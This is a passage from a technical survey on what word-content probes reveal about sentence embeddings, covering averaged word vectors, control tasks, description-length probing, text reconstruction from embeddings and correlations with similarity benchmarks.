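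How many words can be recovered from an average depends heavily on the method. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, averaged trained word vectors of 300 numbers each and tried to recover the words from a dictionary of 100,000. Picking the words closest to the average worked only for sets of two words. A method related to basis pursuit worked for sets of five, and an improved version that first narrowed down the candidates worked for sets of 36. So an average may contain enough information to identify all its words even when simple comparison finds hardly any of them. The word-content probe's task is easier than any of these, since the probe looks for one word among 1,000 and is trained on labelled examples of each.

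Summers-Stay and colleagues also found that related words are easier to recover. With a dictionary of about 538,000 words, they could recover around 20 randomly chosen words from their average, but more than 90 when all the words came from the same neighbourhood of the vector space.

Greedy methods, which pick out one word at a time, have had mixed results. They did poorly in tests by Arora and colleagues, especially with GloVe vectors, but *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) reports that both greedy methods and relatives of basis pursuit effectively recovered the word counts of 50 documents from their embeddings.

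Many applications don't need to recover every word from an embedding. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) points out that full recovery is strictly harder than preserving the dot products between bags of words, which a search engine uses to rank documents by the words they share with a query. An embedding can therefore have too few dimensions to recover all its words but enough to compare texts by shared vocabulary.

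### What the average loses

Addition gives the same result in any order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have identical averages. No probe given only the average can tell the two sentences apart. The minimum and maximum in p-mean do not depend on order either.

Adding information about neighbouring words does not necessarily help an embedding distinguish word order. Arora and colleagues extend the sum of word vectors with a second part, for which they multiply the vectors of each pair of adjacent words position by position and add up the products. But multiplication, like addition, gives the same result in either order. Since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both contain the pairs "dog" with "bites" and "bites" with "man", their extended embeddings are still identical.

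Three of Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks show the cost. Each is a yes-or-no decision in which guessing gives 50%:

- The classifier has to detect whether two adjacent words have changed places, as in "What you are doing out there?" Averaged fastText scores 50.8%, and people score 98%.
- One noun or verb may be a replacement, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". The average scores 54.2%, and people 81.2%.
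- The two halves of a sentence may be in the wrong order, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". The average scores 54.8%, and people 85%.

The few points above 50% on the last task cannot come from word order, because the average doesn't contain it. They must come from some slight difference between the words in the intact sentences and those in the altered ones. The odd-word task is different in principle, because replacing a word changes the average. But only one vector among many changes, and a replacement such as "spoonful" is odd only in relation to the words around it.

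The average also does quite well on some grammatical tasks. Averaged fastText scores 89.1% on whether the main verb is in the past or present tense, 82.1% on whether the subject is singular or plural, and 79.8% on the same question about the object. The average doesn't show which verb is the main one, but this usually doesn't matter because sentences are redundant. In "She smiled at him and walked away", both verbs are in the past tense. Conneau and colleagues found that the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of test sentences. The subject matched the majority of nouns in number in 75.9% of sentences, and the object did in 78.7%.

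Word vectors record tense and number, so their average reflects whichever value is more common in the sentence. Other words must provide additional clues, since both scores for number are higher than the share of sentences in which the more common value is correct.

Similarity between word vectors adds noise to the word-content task but helps with the tense task. Conneau and colleagues built the tense task so that no main verb in the training sentences is also a main verb in the test sentences. A classifier that treats words as separate symbols therefore has no information about the test verb and must rely on the rest of the sentence. Naive Bayes, which works this way, scores only 77.7% on tense. In a trained vector space, an unfamiliar past-tense verb has a vector similar to those of familiar ones, and the probe can use that similarity because averaging preserves it.

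The average even carries information about sentence structure. When the probe had to choose among 20 patterns of main phrases, averaged fastText scored 68.1%, compared with 5% for always choosing the same pattern. Conneau and colleagues suggest that certain kinds of words indicate the pattern. A sentence like "How long before you leave us again?" must contain a question word and often contains an auxiliary verb.

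### A network with random weights

An average is not the only untrained way to combine word vectors. Conneau and colleagues also tested a BiLSTM, the type of network behind InferSent, with random weights and max pooling. In each direction, the state it computes at a word depends on that word and on those it has already processed. The network had learned nothing about sentences, though its input consisted of trained fastText vectors. These are its scores next to those of the average, in per cent:

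| Task | Averaged fastText | Untrained BiLSTM, max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Word content | 91.6 | 88.8 |
| Swapped words | 50.8 | 70.6 |
| Odd word | 54.2 | 73.3 |
| Clause inversion | 54.8 | 68.3 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| Subject number | 82.1 | 85.8 |
| Object number | 79.8 | 81.9 |

Compared with averaging word vectors, the network with random weights scores less than three points lower on word content and up to 20 points higher on the tasks where averaging is close to guessing. Even with random weights, its output depends on word order, because the same word produces a different state when different words come before it. The network also preserves most of the information about which words occurred, and none of the 21 trained encoders in the study had a higher word-content score than it did.

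This result depends on pooling. When Conneau and colleagues kept only the last state from each direction, the untrained BiLSTM's word-content score fell to 43.8%, probably because a word in the middle of the sentence reaches the last state only after many random transformations, mixed with everything processed after it. With max pooling, each word can contribute directly to the embedding in the dimensions where its value is the largest.

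The odd-word score is harder to explain, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence and word order should be of little use. Training barely changed the score, with six of the seven trained versions of the same network scoring between 73.2% and 73.6%. In a preliminary comparison, the untrained network also made different mistakes from people. About half of the sentences were altered, but it classified 83% of them as altered, whereas people judged 62% to be intact. For example, it correctly flagged "I didn't come here to reunite you", where the original verb was "undermine", although people found nothing wrong with the sentence.

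## What a probe score shows: information present, readable or used

Training an encoder to reproduce sentences can make their words much harder for a probe to find, even though this training should force the embedding to preserve them. In an autoencoder, the encoder turns a sentence into an embedding, and the decoder has to generate the same sentence from that embedding. Conneau and colleagues trained three types of encoder in this way, and the word-content scores were only 23.3%, 17.5% and 16.8%, compared with 91.6% for averaged fastText vectors. The 17.5% belongs to the BiLSTM with max pooling, which scored 88.8% before any training.

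Conneau and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may store the words in a complex way that their network could not easily read, although the word-content probe was a logistic regression. The choice of text may also have mattered, since the autoencoders were trained on European Parliament speeches and the probe used sentences from novels. If the decoder never has to produce "eyed", training does little to make the encoder preserve it. But encoders trained to translate the same speeches scored between 41.3% and 58.3%, so the difference in text cannot be the whole explanation.

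Adi and colleagues had already seen something similar in 2016. As they enlarged the embedding of their autoencoder, the autoencoder kept getting better at reproducing sentences, but its word-content score peaked at 750 dimensions. They suggested a different explanation, that a strong decoder needs less information from the encoder. A decoder that has learned English can predict that "a cup of" probably continues with "tea" or "coffee", so the embedding only has to supply enough information to choose between them.

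### Three different claims

People often take a probe score as evidence for three claims that are not always true together. A word is present in an embedding if the embedding reduces uncertainty about whether the sentence contains it. It is readable if a particular readout, trained on a particular amount of data, can recover it. It is used if removing it from the embedding would change the result of some task, either the encoder's own training task or a later one such as classifying film reviews.

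Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the sentence contains "tea" when exactly one of them is 1. The information about the word is fully present, because anyone who knows the rule can tell every time whether the sentence contains it. But no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right, while a network with one hidden layer can get all four. A classifier for film reviews might use neither number, even though the information is there.

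### No encoder can add information

Information theory makes "present" precise. Let W be the listed word that a sentence contains, S the sentence and R its embedding. The uncertainty about W before seeing anything is its entropy,

H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

which is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, for 1,000 equally common words. The mutual information between the word and the embedding is the part of this uncertainty that the embedding removes:

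I(W; R) = H(W) − H(W | R)

The sentence itself removes all of it, so I(W; S) is 9.97 bits.

The encoder computes R from S and nothing else. Someone who already has the sentence therefore learns nothing new from the embedding, and I(W; S, R) equals I(W; S). Someone who has only the embedding cannot know more than someone who has both, so I(W; R) is at most I(W; S, R). Together these give

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; S)

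The data-processing inequality implies that an encoder's embedding of a sentence cannot contain more information about the words, or about anything else in the sentence, than the sentence itself does.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the two sides of the inequality are equal if BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, because the vectors then identify the sentence. They consider this assumption mild because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences. Their theorem concerns BERT's vectors for all the tokens, but the argument also works for a single sentence embedding.

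Word content requires even less, only that sentences with different listed words have different embeddings. An average of word vectors loses word order, but word content doesn't depend on order. Averaged fastText and the autoencoders therefore probably all contain close to the full 9.97 bits. Their scores differ because the words are easier to extract from some embeddings than from others.

The explanation by Adi and colleagues is then also a claim about how easily the words can be extracted. With a strong decoder, training puts less pressure on the encoder to make the words easy to recover, but traces of them may remain in tiny differences between vectors.

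A probe provides a lower bound on the mutual information. If q(w | R) is the probability that the probe gives to word w, its cross-entropy H_q(W | R) is the average of −log₂ q(correct word | R) over the test sentences, and

I(W; R) ≥ H(W) − H_q(W | R)

A probe with a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits would show that the embedding contains at least about 8.5 bits. A poor probe gives a low bound, and the true value may be much higher, so a low word-content score cannot prove that the words are missing. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. The usual advice had been to keep probes simple.

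Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how hard it is to measure presence separately from readability. In eleven languages, they estimated how much information BERT's vector for a word contains about the word's part of speech, and compared this with the word's fixed fastText vector. According to their theory, BERT's vector cannot contain less of this information than the fastText vector. But in six of the languages, the estimate for BERT was equal or slightly lower. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. The probes had limited training data, and the information was evidently easier to extract from the fastText vectors. Pimentel and colleagues call on researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, but do not offer a definition themselves.

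They also propose measuring what an embedding adds to a simpler version of itself. For a property T and a control function c that removes the context, the gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

For word content, c would keep only the words of the sentence. These words alone determine the right answer, so both terms are 9.97 bits and the gain is zero. A word-content score therefore cannot show that an encoder has derived anything from context.

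### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were worried about the opposite error, in which a powerful probe learns the task by itself and the embedding gets the credit. Their remedy is to give the same probe a meaningless task. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn this only by memorizing the tag of each word. They then compute

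selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high control score indicates that it could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words. When its hidden layer was reduced to ten units, its control score fell to 80.6%, while its real-task score fell by only 0.1 points.

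This method does not work for word content, because the labels are already arbitrary. If "eyed" is class 417, a control task might relabel it as class 82, and the probe would do just as well, so selectivity would be zero for every encoder.

A control task is a kind of word-content test, because the probe has to identify the word before it can look up the tag. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate at part-of-speech tagging than probes on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. They suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which may also explain that layer's small lead in part-of-speech tagging.

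Pimentel and colleagues object that probes get higher selectivity scores for being bad at memorizing, even though memorizing is part of knowing a language. This objection is particularly strong for word content, because the probe is supposed to memorize which pattern belongs to which word.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. It replaces the usual classifier with a prompt to the language model. This method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The random tags depend on word identity, so a representation that contains word identity can help predict them.

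Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining AI models, presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to check whether probes rely only on position. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the true labels among states from the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between state and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

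The obvious shortcut for a word-content probe is to guess the listed word from the rest of the sentence, since "skeptically" makes "eyed" more likely. A control would delete the listed word from every sentence before encoding it, then train the probe again. Any remaining accuracy would come from context, and the difference between the two scores would better measure how well the embedding preserves the word itself.

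### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to get a good prediction. In their setup, a sender has the embeddings and the right answers, and a receiver has only the embeddings. They measure effort as the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the answers.

If the sender and receiver ignore the embeddings, sending n answers from K equally likely classes takes n log₂ K bits. For the word-content task's 100,000 training sentences, that is about 997,000 bits. A probe shortens the message, because an answer to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But the receiver also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to describe it.

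The online code avoids sending the probe directly. The sender transmits the first block of answers at full cost. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then train again on everything sent so far. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(answers in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of answers in the first block and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct answers in the next. With the block sizes that Voita and Titov used, the word-content task would start with 100 sentences at 9.97 bits each. The probe would learn from those and encode the next 100, learn from 200 and encode the next 200, and continue up to 100,000.

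Two encoders with the same final accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. If a probe reaches 90% after 10,000 sentences with one encoder but only near the end of the training data with another, the code for the first is much shorter. Part of the code length would be the same for all encoders, because after 100 sentences the probe has seen at most 100 of the 1,000 words.

A second method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

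L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that both sides agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far β has moved from α, which gives the length of the weights' description. The second is the average length of the description of the answers yᵢ given the embeddings xᵢ, with weights θ drawn from β. A simple pattern needs few precise weights, so their description is short.

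Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a network with two hidden layers. With the first layer of ELMo, accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags. The online code took 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones, more than five times as many. With ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was still much longer, at 302,000 bits against 173,000.

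Description length is also consistent with the information-theoretic view, since the bits saved per answer cannot on average exceed the mutual information. Unlike mutual information, it also reflects how hard the information is to extract. If the autoencoders do store words in a complex way, a large enough network might eventually recover them, but the description would still be long.

### Information that the training task does not need

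A probe may easily read a word from a sentence's encoding even if that word played no part in the encoder's training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this for tense with MultiNLI, a set of about 393,000 training sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 pairs where both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense cannot help to classify these pairs, because it is always the same.

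They trained four encoders on the past-tense pairs, and the same four on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed them all for tense. Accuracy was 78.4% to 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 80.4% to 82.9% after training on mixed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were so similar that one could hardly tell from them which encoders had learned a task in which tense could matter.

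Most of this information came from the GloVe vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the whole dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 74.6–83.7% to 60.1–63.0%. It stayed above chance even when the training pairs were all in the past tense.

They also built an artificial task close to word content. The encoder processed strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether two strings started with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted the letter c at a random later position, where it did not affect the answer. The trained network solved the task perfectly, yet a probe could tell from a string's embedding whether it contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, so the encoder had preserved a "word" that was irrelevant to its task.

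Ravichander and colleagues then tried to remove information about the letter c from the embeddings. They trained the encoder to solve the task while preventing a second classifier from detecting c. That classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, but a new classifier trained on the finished embeddings still detected c with at least 94.5% accuracy. The second classifier's failure therefore showed only that it could no longer detect the letter.

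Testing whether a task uses the information therefore requires changing the embedding and measuring the effect on the task. If performance stays the same after the information has been fully removed, the task does not need it. A drop is harder to interpret, because the removal may have damaged something else. Probing is still informative for someone who plans to use the embeddings for a new task, since it shows what information a classifier could use, regardless of why the encoder preserved it.

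### Reconstructing the text

A decoder that generates the whole sentence from its embedding is a much stronger readout than a probe for one word. In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) trained such decoders for nine encoders on 1.4 million news sentences of at most 15 tokens. They measured how often the output was identical to the original sentence and how often it contained exactly the same words in any order.

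Averaged word vectors did best at recovering the right words. In one example, the original sentence, with its quotation marks removed, was "the point is, stoller adds, i'm not sure". The decoder for the averages produced "i'm sure, it is the point, stoller adds", which has nearly all the words but the opposite meaning. The decoder for Sentence-BERT's embedding produced a sentence starting "well, i don't know, it's my question", which shares little of the wording but is closer in meaning. Sentence-BERT came seventh out of nine on exact reconstruction but first on later tasks. But the decoders had only one attempt at each sentence, so the results may reflect the decoders as much as the embeddings.

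*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder that corrects its own guesses. One network guesses the text from its embedding, and the original encoder then embeds the guess. A second network takes both embeddings, their difference and the guessed text, and produces a better guess. The encoding and correction steps can be repeated many times.

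They tested the method on 32-token Wikipedia passages, which the encoder GTR-base had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first guesses were never exactly right, although their token overlap score was already 67 out of 100. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% of the passages were exactly right. A search that followed several candidate texts at once raised this to 92%. The embeddings did not change, so the rise from 0% to 92% came entirely from the readout.

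Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, replicated this result with 94% exact matches and found that reconstruction depends heavily on the text lengths used in training. Morris and colleagues had recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts embedded by OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, using a decoder trained on texts of that length. Seputis and colleagues had only a decoder trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered 4.8%. Someone who saw only the 4.8% figure might conclude that the embeddings contained little of the wording.

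A strong decoder can also fill in words from its knowledge of English, as Adi and colleagues had suspected. Passwords are a useful check because they are much harder to guess. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "mafia4", and 4% of hard ones from OpenAI embeddings. Some of the exact spelling must therefore come from the embedding.

Text can also be partly recovered from more recent commercial embeddings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained decoders for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and GTR-base, and tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With at most five rounds of correction, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from the OpenAI model, ignoring capital letters. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health texts easier to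 recover. From GTR-base they recovered 11.1% and 14.8%, far below the 92% that Morris and colleagues recovered using different texts and a much longer search. Elaasar and Lopes warn that another method might rank the three models differently.

Reconstruction also depends on details of the embedding that a search engine barely uses. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in GTR's embeddings, search quality fell by 2%, but the reconstruction score fell by 87%. Seputis and colleagues found a similar effect when they rounded the numbers to 8 bits. On one dataset, the reconstruction score dropped from 59.1 to 19.0 while search quality did not change. The decoders had been trained on clean embeddings, though, and one trained on noisy or rounded embeddings might recover more.

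### A proof that the information is there

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved an assumption of the kind Pimentel and colleagues made. Their proof covers transformers in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in most chatbots. In these models, with probability one, any two different prompts lead to different vectors at the last token.

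The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues can construct weights that give different vectors, so the function is not zero for all weights. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of being in the set where the vectors match, and ordinary training steps cannot move them into it. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers also found no two prompts with the same vector.

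The proof assumes exact real numbers, but actual models use finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes while extending the proof to a model's output probabilities. More importantly, the theorem shows that the information is present, but not how easily the text can be recovered. Nikolaou and colleagues do recover prompts exactly, but from the vectors at all positions. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one produces the right first vector, then moves on to the second token. Last-token pooling keeps only the last vector, and they leave efficient recovery from that vector alone to future work.

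Even with a vector for every position, recovering the text depends on how extensive the search is. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method to recover ten-token texts from the vectors of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly with up to 1,000 optimization steps and 2,000 candidate words per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Most of the failures involved common function words.

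Information can also be readable for one purpose and useless for another. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) kept the weights of the language model Llama 3.1 8B fixed and optimized a single input vector until the model responded to it by reproducing a chosen text. This worked for every text they tried, including a set that averaged 237 tokens, but they could not get the model to do anything else with the stored text without further training.

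### What a word-content score supports

The table assumes that the readout is logistic regression trained on the standard 100,000 sentences.

| Claim | High score, such as 90% | Low score, such as 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding contains information about the listed words | Yes, although the probe may infer some words from context | Yes, if the score is well above 0.1%, but how much is unknown |
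| A linear classifier can find the listed word | Yes, in most sentences | Not reliably with this amount of training data |
| A stronger readout could recover the whole sentence | Unknown, because the probe looks for only one word and ignores order | Unknown, because the words may be there in a form that the probe cannot read |
| The encoder's training task needed the words | Unknown, because encoders also preserve irrelevant information | Unknown, because even autoencoders can score this low |
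| A later task uses the words | Unknown without a test that removes them | Unknown, although a simple classifier would find individual words hard to use |

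## Whether word-content scores predict performance on meaning tasks

Two studies from 2018 reached different conclusions about whether encoders with higher word-content scores also do better on meaning tasks. Conneau and colleagues compared the probing scores of more than 40 embeddings with their scores on SentEval's transfer and similarity tasks. Word content had a significant positive correlation with every task, a better record than any other probe's. They took this as a sign that the tasks require little abstract knowledge and that an encoder can do fairly well using the words alone.

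Perone and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their eleven encoders and did not find it. Their best encoder on word content, p-mean, ranked between third and eighth on the nine classification tasks. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, then calculated rank correlations from the same results. Averaged over the nine tasks, word content had the lowest correlation of the ten probes, 0.04, and sentence length had the highest, 0.83.

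The studies also disagree about sentence length. In the data of Conneau and colleagues, scores on the sentence-length probe had a significant negative correlation with performance on most tasks, which they attributed to better encoders abstracting away from such superficial properties. The 2019 paper suggested nearly the opposite, that superficial properties may help on the transfer tasks. Both studies used largely the same tasks, so the difference most likely comes from the encoders.

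### The same correlation in two sets of encoders

Both studies report results on the STS Benchmark, a selection of English sentence pairs from the STS competitions of 2012 to 2017. Both also used SentEval's trained readout for it, so the results are comparable. To calculate Spearman's rank correlation, one ranks the n encoders on each test, takes the difference d between each encoder's two ranks, and computes

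ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Encoders with equal scores share the average of their ranks. (Ties make the formula slightly inexact, but not enough to change the second decimal here.) These are the eleven encoders of Perone and colleagues:

| Encoder | Word content (%) | Rank | STS Benchmark | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-mean | 98.85 | 1 | 0.72 | 5 | 16 |
| InferSent | 95.18 | 2 | 0.77 | 2 | 0 |
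| Averaged fastText | 91.09 | 3 | 0.70 | 6 | 9 |
| Averaged word2vec | 90.20 | 4 | 0.64 | 10 | 36 |
| ELMo, all layers | 89.90 | 5 | 0.65 | 8.5 | 12.25 |
| ELMo, all layers, more training text | 88.86 | 6 | 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| Averaged GloVe | 88.69 | 7 | 0.65 | 8.5 | 2.25 |
| Skip-Thought | 79.64 | 8 | 0.75 | 4 | 16 |
| ELMo, top layer | 72.78 | 9 | 0.62 | 11 | 4 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder (averaging) | 60.06 | 10 | 0.76 | 3 | 49 |
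| Universal Sentence Encoder (transformer) | 54.19 | 11 | 0.78 | 1 | 100 |

The squared differences add up to 245.5, so ρ = 1 − 1,473/1,320 = −0.12. The trained readout is not the cause of this weak correlation. Perone and colleagues used cosine similarity on the yearly STS sets from 2012 to 2016, and there the correlation between word content and the average score is −0.01.

Conneau and colleagues trained a BiLSTM with max pooling on seven different tasks and also tested it untrained. The eight resulting encoders look quite different:

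| Training of the BiLSTM | Word content (%) | Rank | STS Benchmark (×100) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 1 | 70.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Entailment | 87.3 | 2 | 76.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Translation into French | 58.3 | 3.5 | 68.8 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Translation into Finnish | 58.3 | 3.5 | 69.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Translation into German | 56.0 | 5 | 68.7 | 6 | 1 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 35.7 | 6 | 71.5 | 2 | 16 |
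| Reproducing the sentence | 17.5 | 7 | 55.1 | 7 | 0 |
| Producing a parse tree | 10.3 | 8 | 36.1 | 8 | 0 |

Here the squared rank differences sum to 24.5, which gives ρ = 1 − 147/504 = +0.71. Conneau and colleagues used the same eight conditions for two other types of network, and the correlation across all 24 encoders is also +0.71.

With only eight encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so +0.71 falls just short. The correlation for 24 encoders is far above its threshold of about 0.41, although the encoders are not really independent. For instance, the three trained on translation have almost the same scores. The −0.12 for the other set is indistinguishable from zero, so the conflict is only between a clear positive correlation and no correlation.

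### Why the results differ

Seven of the eleven encoders average vectors trained at the level of words: GloVe, fastText, word2vec, p-mean and the three versions of ELMo. The other four, InferSent, Skip-Thought and the two versions of the Universal Sentence Encoder, learned from whole sentences. All four score higher on the STS Benchmark than any of the seven averages, but their mean word-content score is lower, at 72% against 89%. Among the seven averages, the correlation between word-content and STS Benchmark scores is +0.72. It disappears across all eleven encoders, because training on sentences raises STS Benchmark scores for reasons that have little to do with how easily a probe can find the words.

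The Universal Sentence Encoder has the largest influence on the correlation between word-content and STS Benchmark scores. Its transformer version has the lowest word-content score of the eleven encoders, 54.19%, and the highest STS Benchmark score, 0.78. Averaged word2vec, which uses fixed word vectors trained on the words that occur near each other, scores 90.20% and 0.64. Removing both versions changes the correlation from −0.12 across all eleven encoders to +0.49 across the remaining nine. InferSent ranks second on both tests, so an encoder can score high on word content and still do well on similarity.

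The encoders of Conneau and colleagues all start from the same fastText vectors, so differences in word content mainly reflect how each network and its training change those vectors. Of the two encoders at the bottom of both rankings, one was trained to reproduce the sentence and the other to produce its parse tree. The correct parse output for "Dikoya is a village in Sri Lanka" is a string of grammatical labels with no words, and it would be the same for a sentence about a town in Peru. Such training does little to make a network distinguish between words, and similarity of meaning is hard to judge without knowing which words a sentence contains. Leaving out these two encoders lowers the correlation from +0.71 across all eight to +0.29 across the other six.

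The results for all 24 encoders suggest how to reconcile the two studies. Seven encoders score below 25% on word content, and none of them scores above 58.3 on the STS Benchmark. The other 17 score from 29.2% to 88.8% on word content and from 54.8 to 76.6 on the STS Benchmark, but the correlation between the two is only +0.23, which could easily be chance. All eleven of Perone and colleagues' encoders score above 54% on word content, and in that range there is hardly any relationship in Conneau and colleagues' data either. A very low word-content score is therefore a warning sign, but whether an encoder scores 55% or 95% does little to predict its performance on similarity tasks. The 25% cut-off was chosen after looking at the data, so it still needs testing on other encoders.

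The correlation between sentence-length scores and the STS Benchmark depends even more on which encoders are compared. It is −0.93 among the eight BiLSTMs and +0.13 among the eleven encoders of Perone and colleagues. The BiLSTM trained to reproduce sentences and the one trained to produce parse trees score highest on length (99.1% and 93.3%) and lowest on similarity. Among the encoders of Perone and colleagues, a version of ELMo scores highest on length, and versions of ELMo also came first on five of the nine classification tasks. Neither correlation shows that encoding sentence length makes an encoder better or worse.

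### Differences between tasks

The correlations behind the average of 0.04 also differ widely between tasks. In the results of Perone and colleagues, the rank correlation between word content and accuracy is +0.69 for detecting paraphrases, +0.49 for classifying short opinion phrases, close to zero for film reviews, and −0.48 for sorting questions by the type of answer they call for. This order is plausible because shared words help show whether two news sentences are paraphrases, but with eleven encoders, only the paraphrase result is statistically significant.

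The direct comparison between the Universal Sentence Encoder and averaged word2vec follows the same order. The transformer version of the Universal Sentence Encoder scores about ten points higher on question types (93.8% against 83.6%). Averaged word2vec scores about one point higher on paraphrases and opinion phrases, although it scores much lower on the STS Benchmark.

Perone and colleagues proposed another predictor: how closely the task resembles the encoder's training. InferSent was trained on sentence pairs labelled for entailment and had the best result on SICK-E, an entailment test. The Universal Sentence Encoder was trained partly on web pages with questions and answers and had the best result on classifying questions by type. This would explain why no probe predicts every task, but the evidence is a few cases that Perone and colleagues picked out after seeing the results.

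Other predictors of benchmark scores vary just as much. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) tests neighbourhood retention on many datasets from MTEB, the large benchmark for embedding models. The rank correlation between this measure and the models' scores is 0.946 on a Greek dataset and −0.230 on another.

The benchmark rankings that a probe has to predict are not very stable either. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrites test texts, for example by expanding, summarising or translating them, and ranks the models again. It compares the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average for English was 0.555, so roughly 22% of the pairs swapped, and no word-content score could closely match both the old and new rankings. Changes to vocabulary and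 style affected the rankings least.

### Embedding size and other hidden causes

Embedding size may explain a correlation between word-content scores and performance on meaning tasks, because it could affect both. In 2019, Eger and colleagues trained word2vec vectors of different sizes and averaged them to represent sentences. Larger vectors gave better results across six transfer tasks, with diminishing returns. At equal size, the Universal Sentence Encoder did little or no better than the averages on these tasks. Larger vectors should also make individual words easier to detect.

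Compared with the three averages of fixed word vectors, p-mean has a higher word-content score, a higher STS Benchmark score and better results on seven of the nine classification tasks. But its embeddings also have 3,600 numbers instead of 300, and it uses more sets of word vectors and adds minimum and maximum pooling. Any of these differences could explain its better results, so the comparison does not show that p-mean does better because a probe can identify its words more easily.

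*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) shows how much a hidden cause can affect a correlation. It tests ways to predict how many separate propositions a sentence contains. Token count had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the reference annotation, higher than two of the three probes trained on sentence embeddings. But longer sentences tend to contain more propositions. With length held constant, the correlation for token count was indistinguishable from zero, while the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. Perone and colleagues' table of correlations between word content and transfer tasks does not control for embedding size in this way.

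Conneau and colleagues found that a BiLSTM with max pooling did better on most transfer tasks when trained on entailment than when trained on translation, although the translation models did better on most probes. Word content was the only probe on which the entailment model was clearly ahead, with 87.3% against at most 58.3% for the translation models. They suggested that entailment training may lead to better transfer results because it preserves shallow features of words that help on those tasks.

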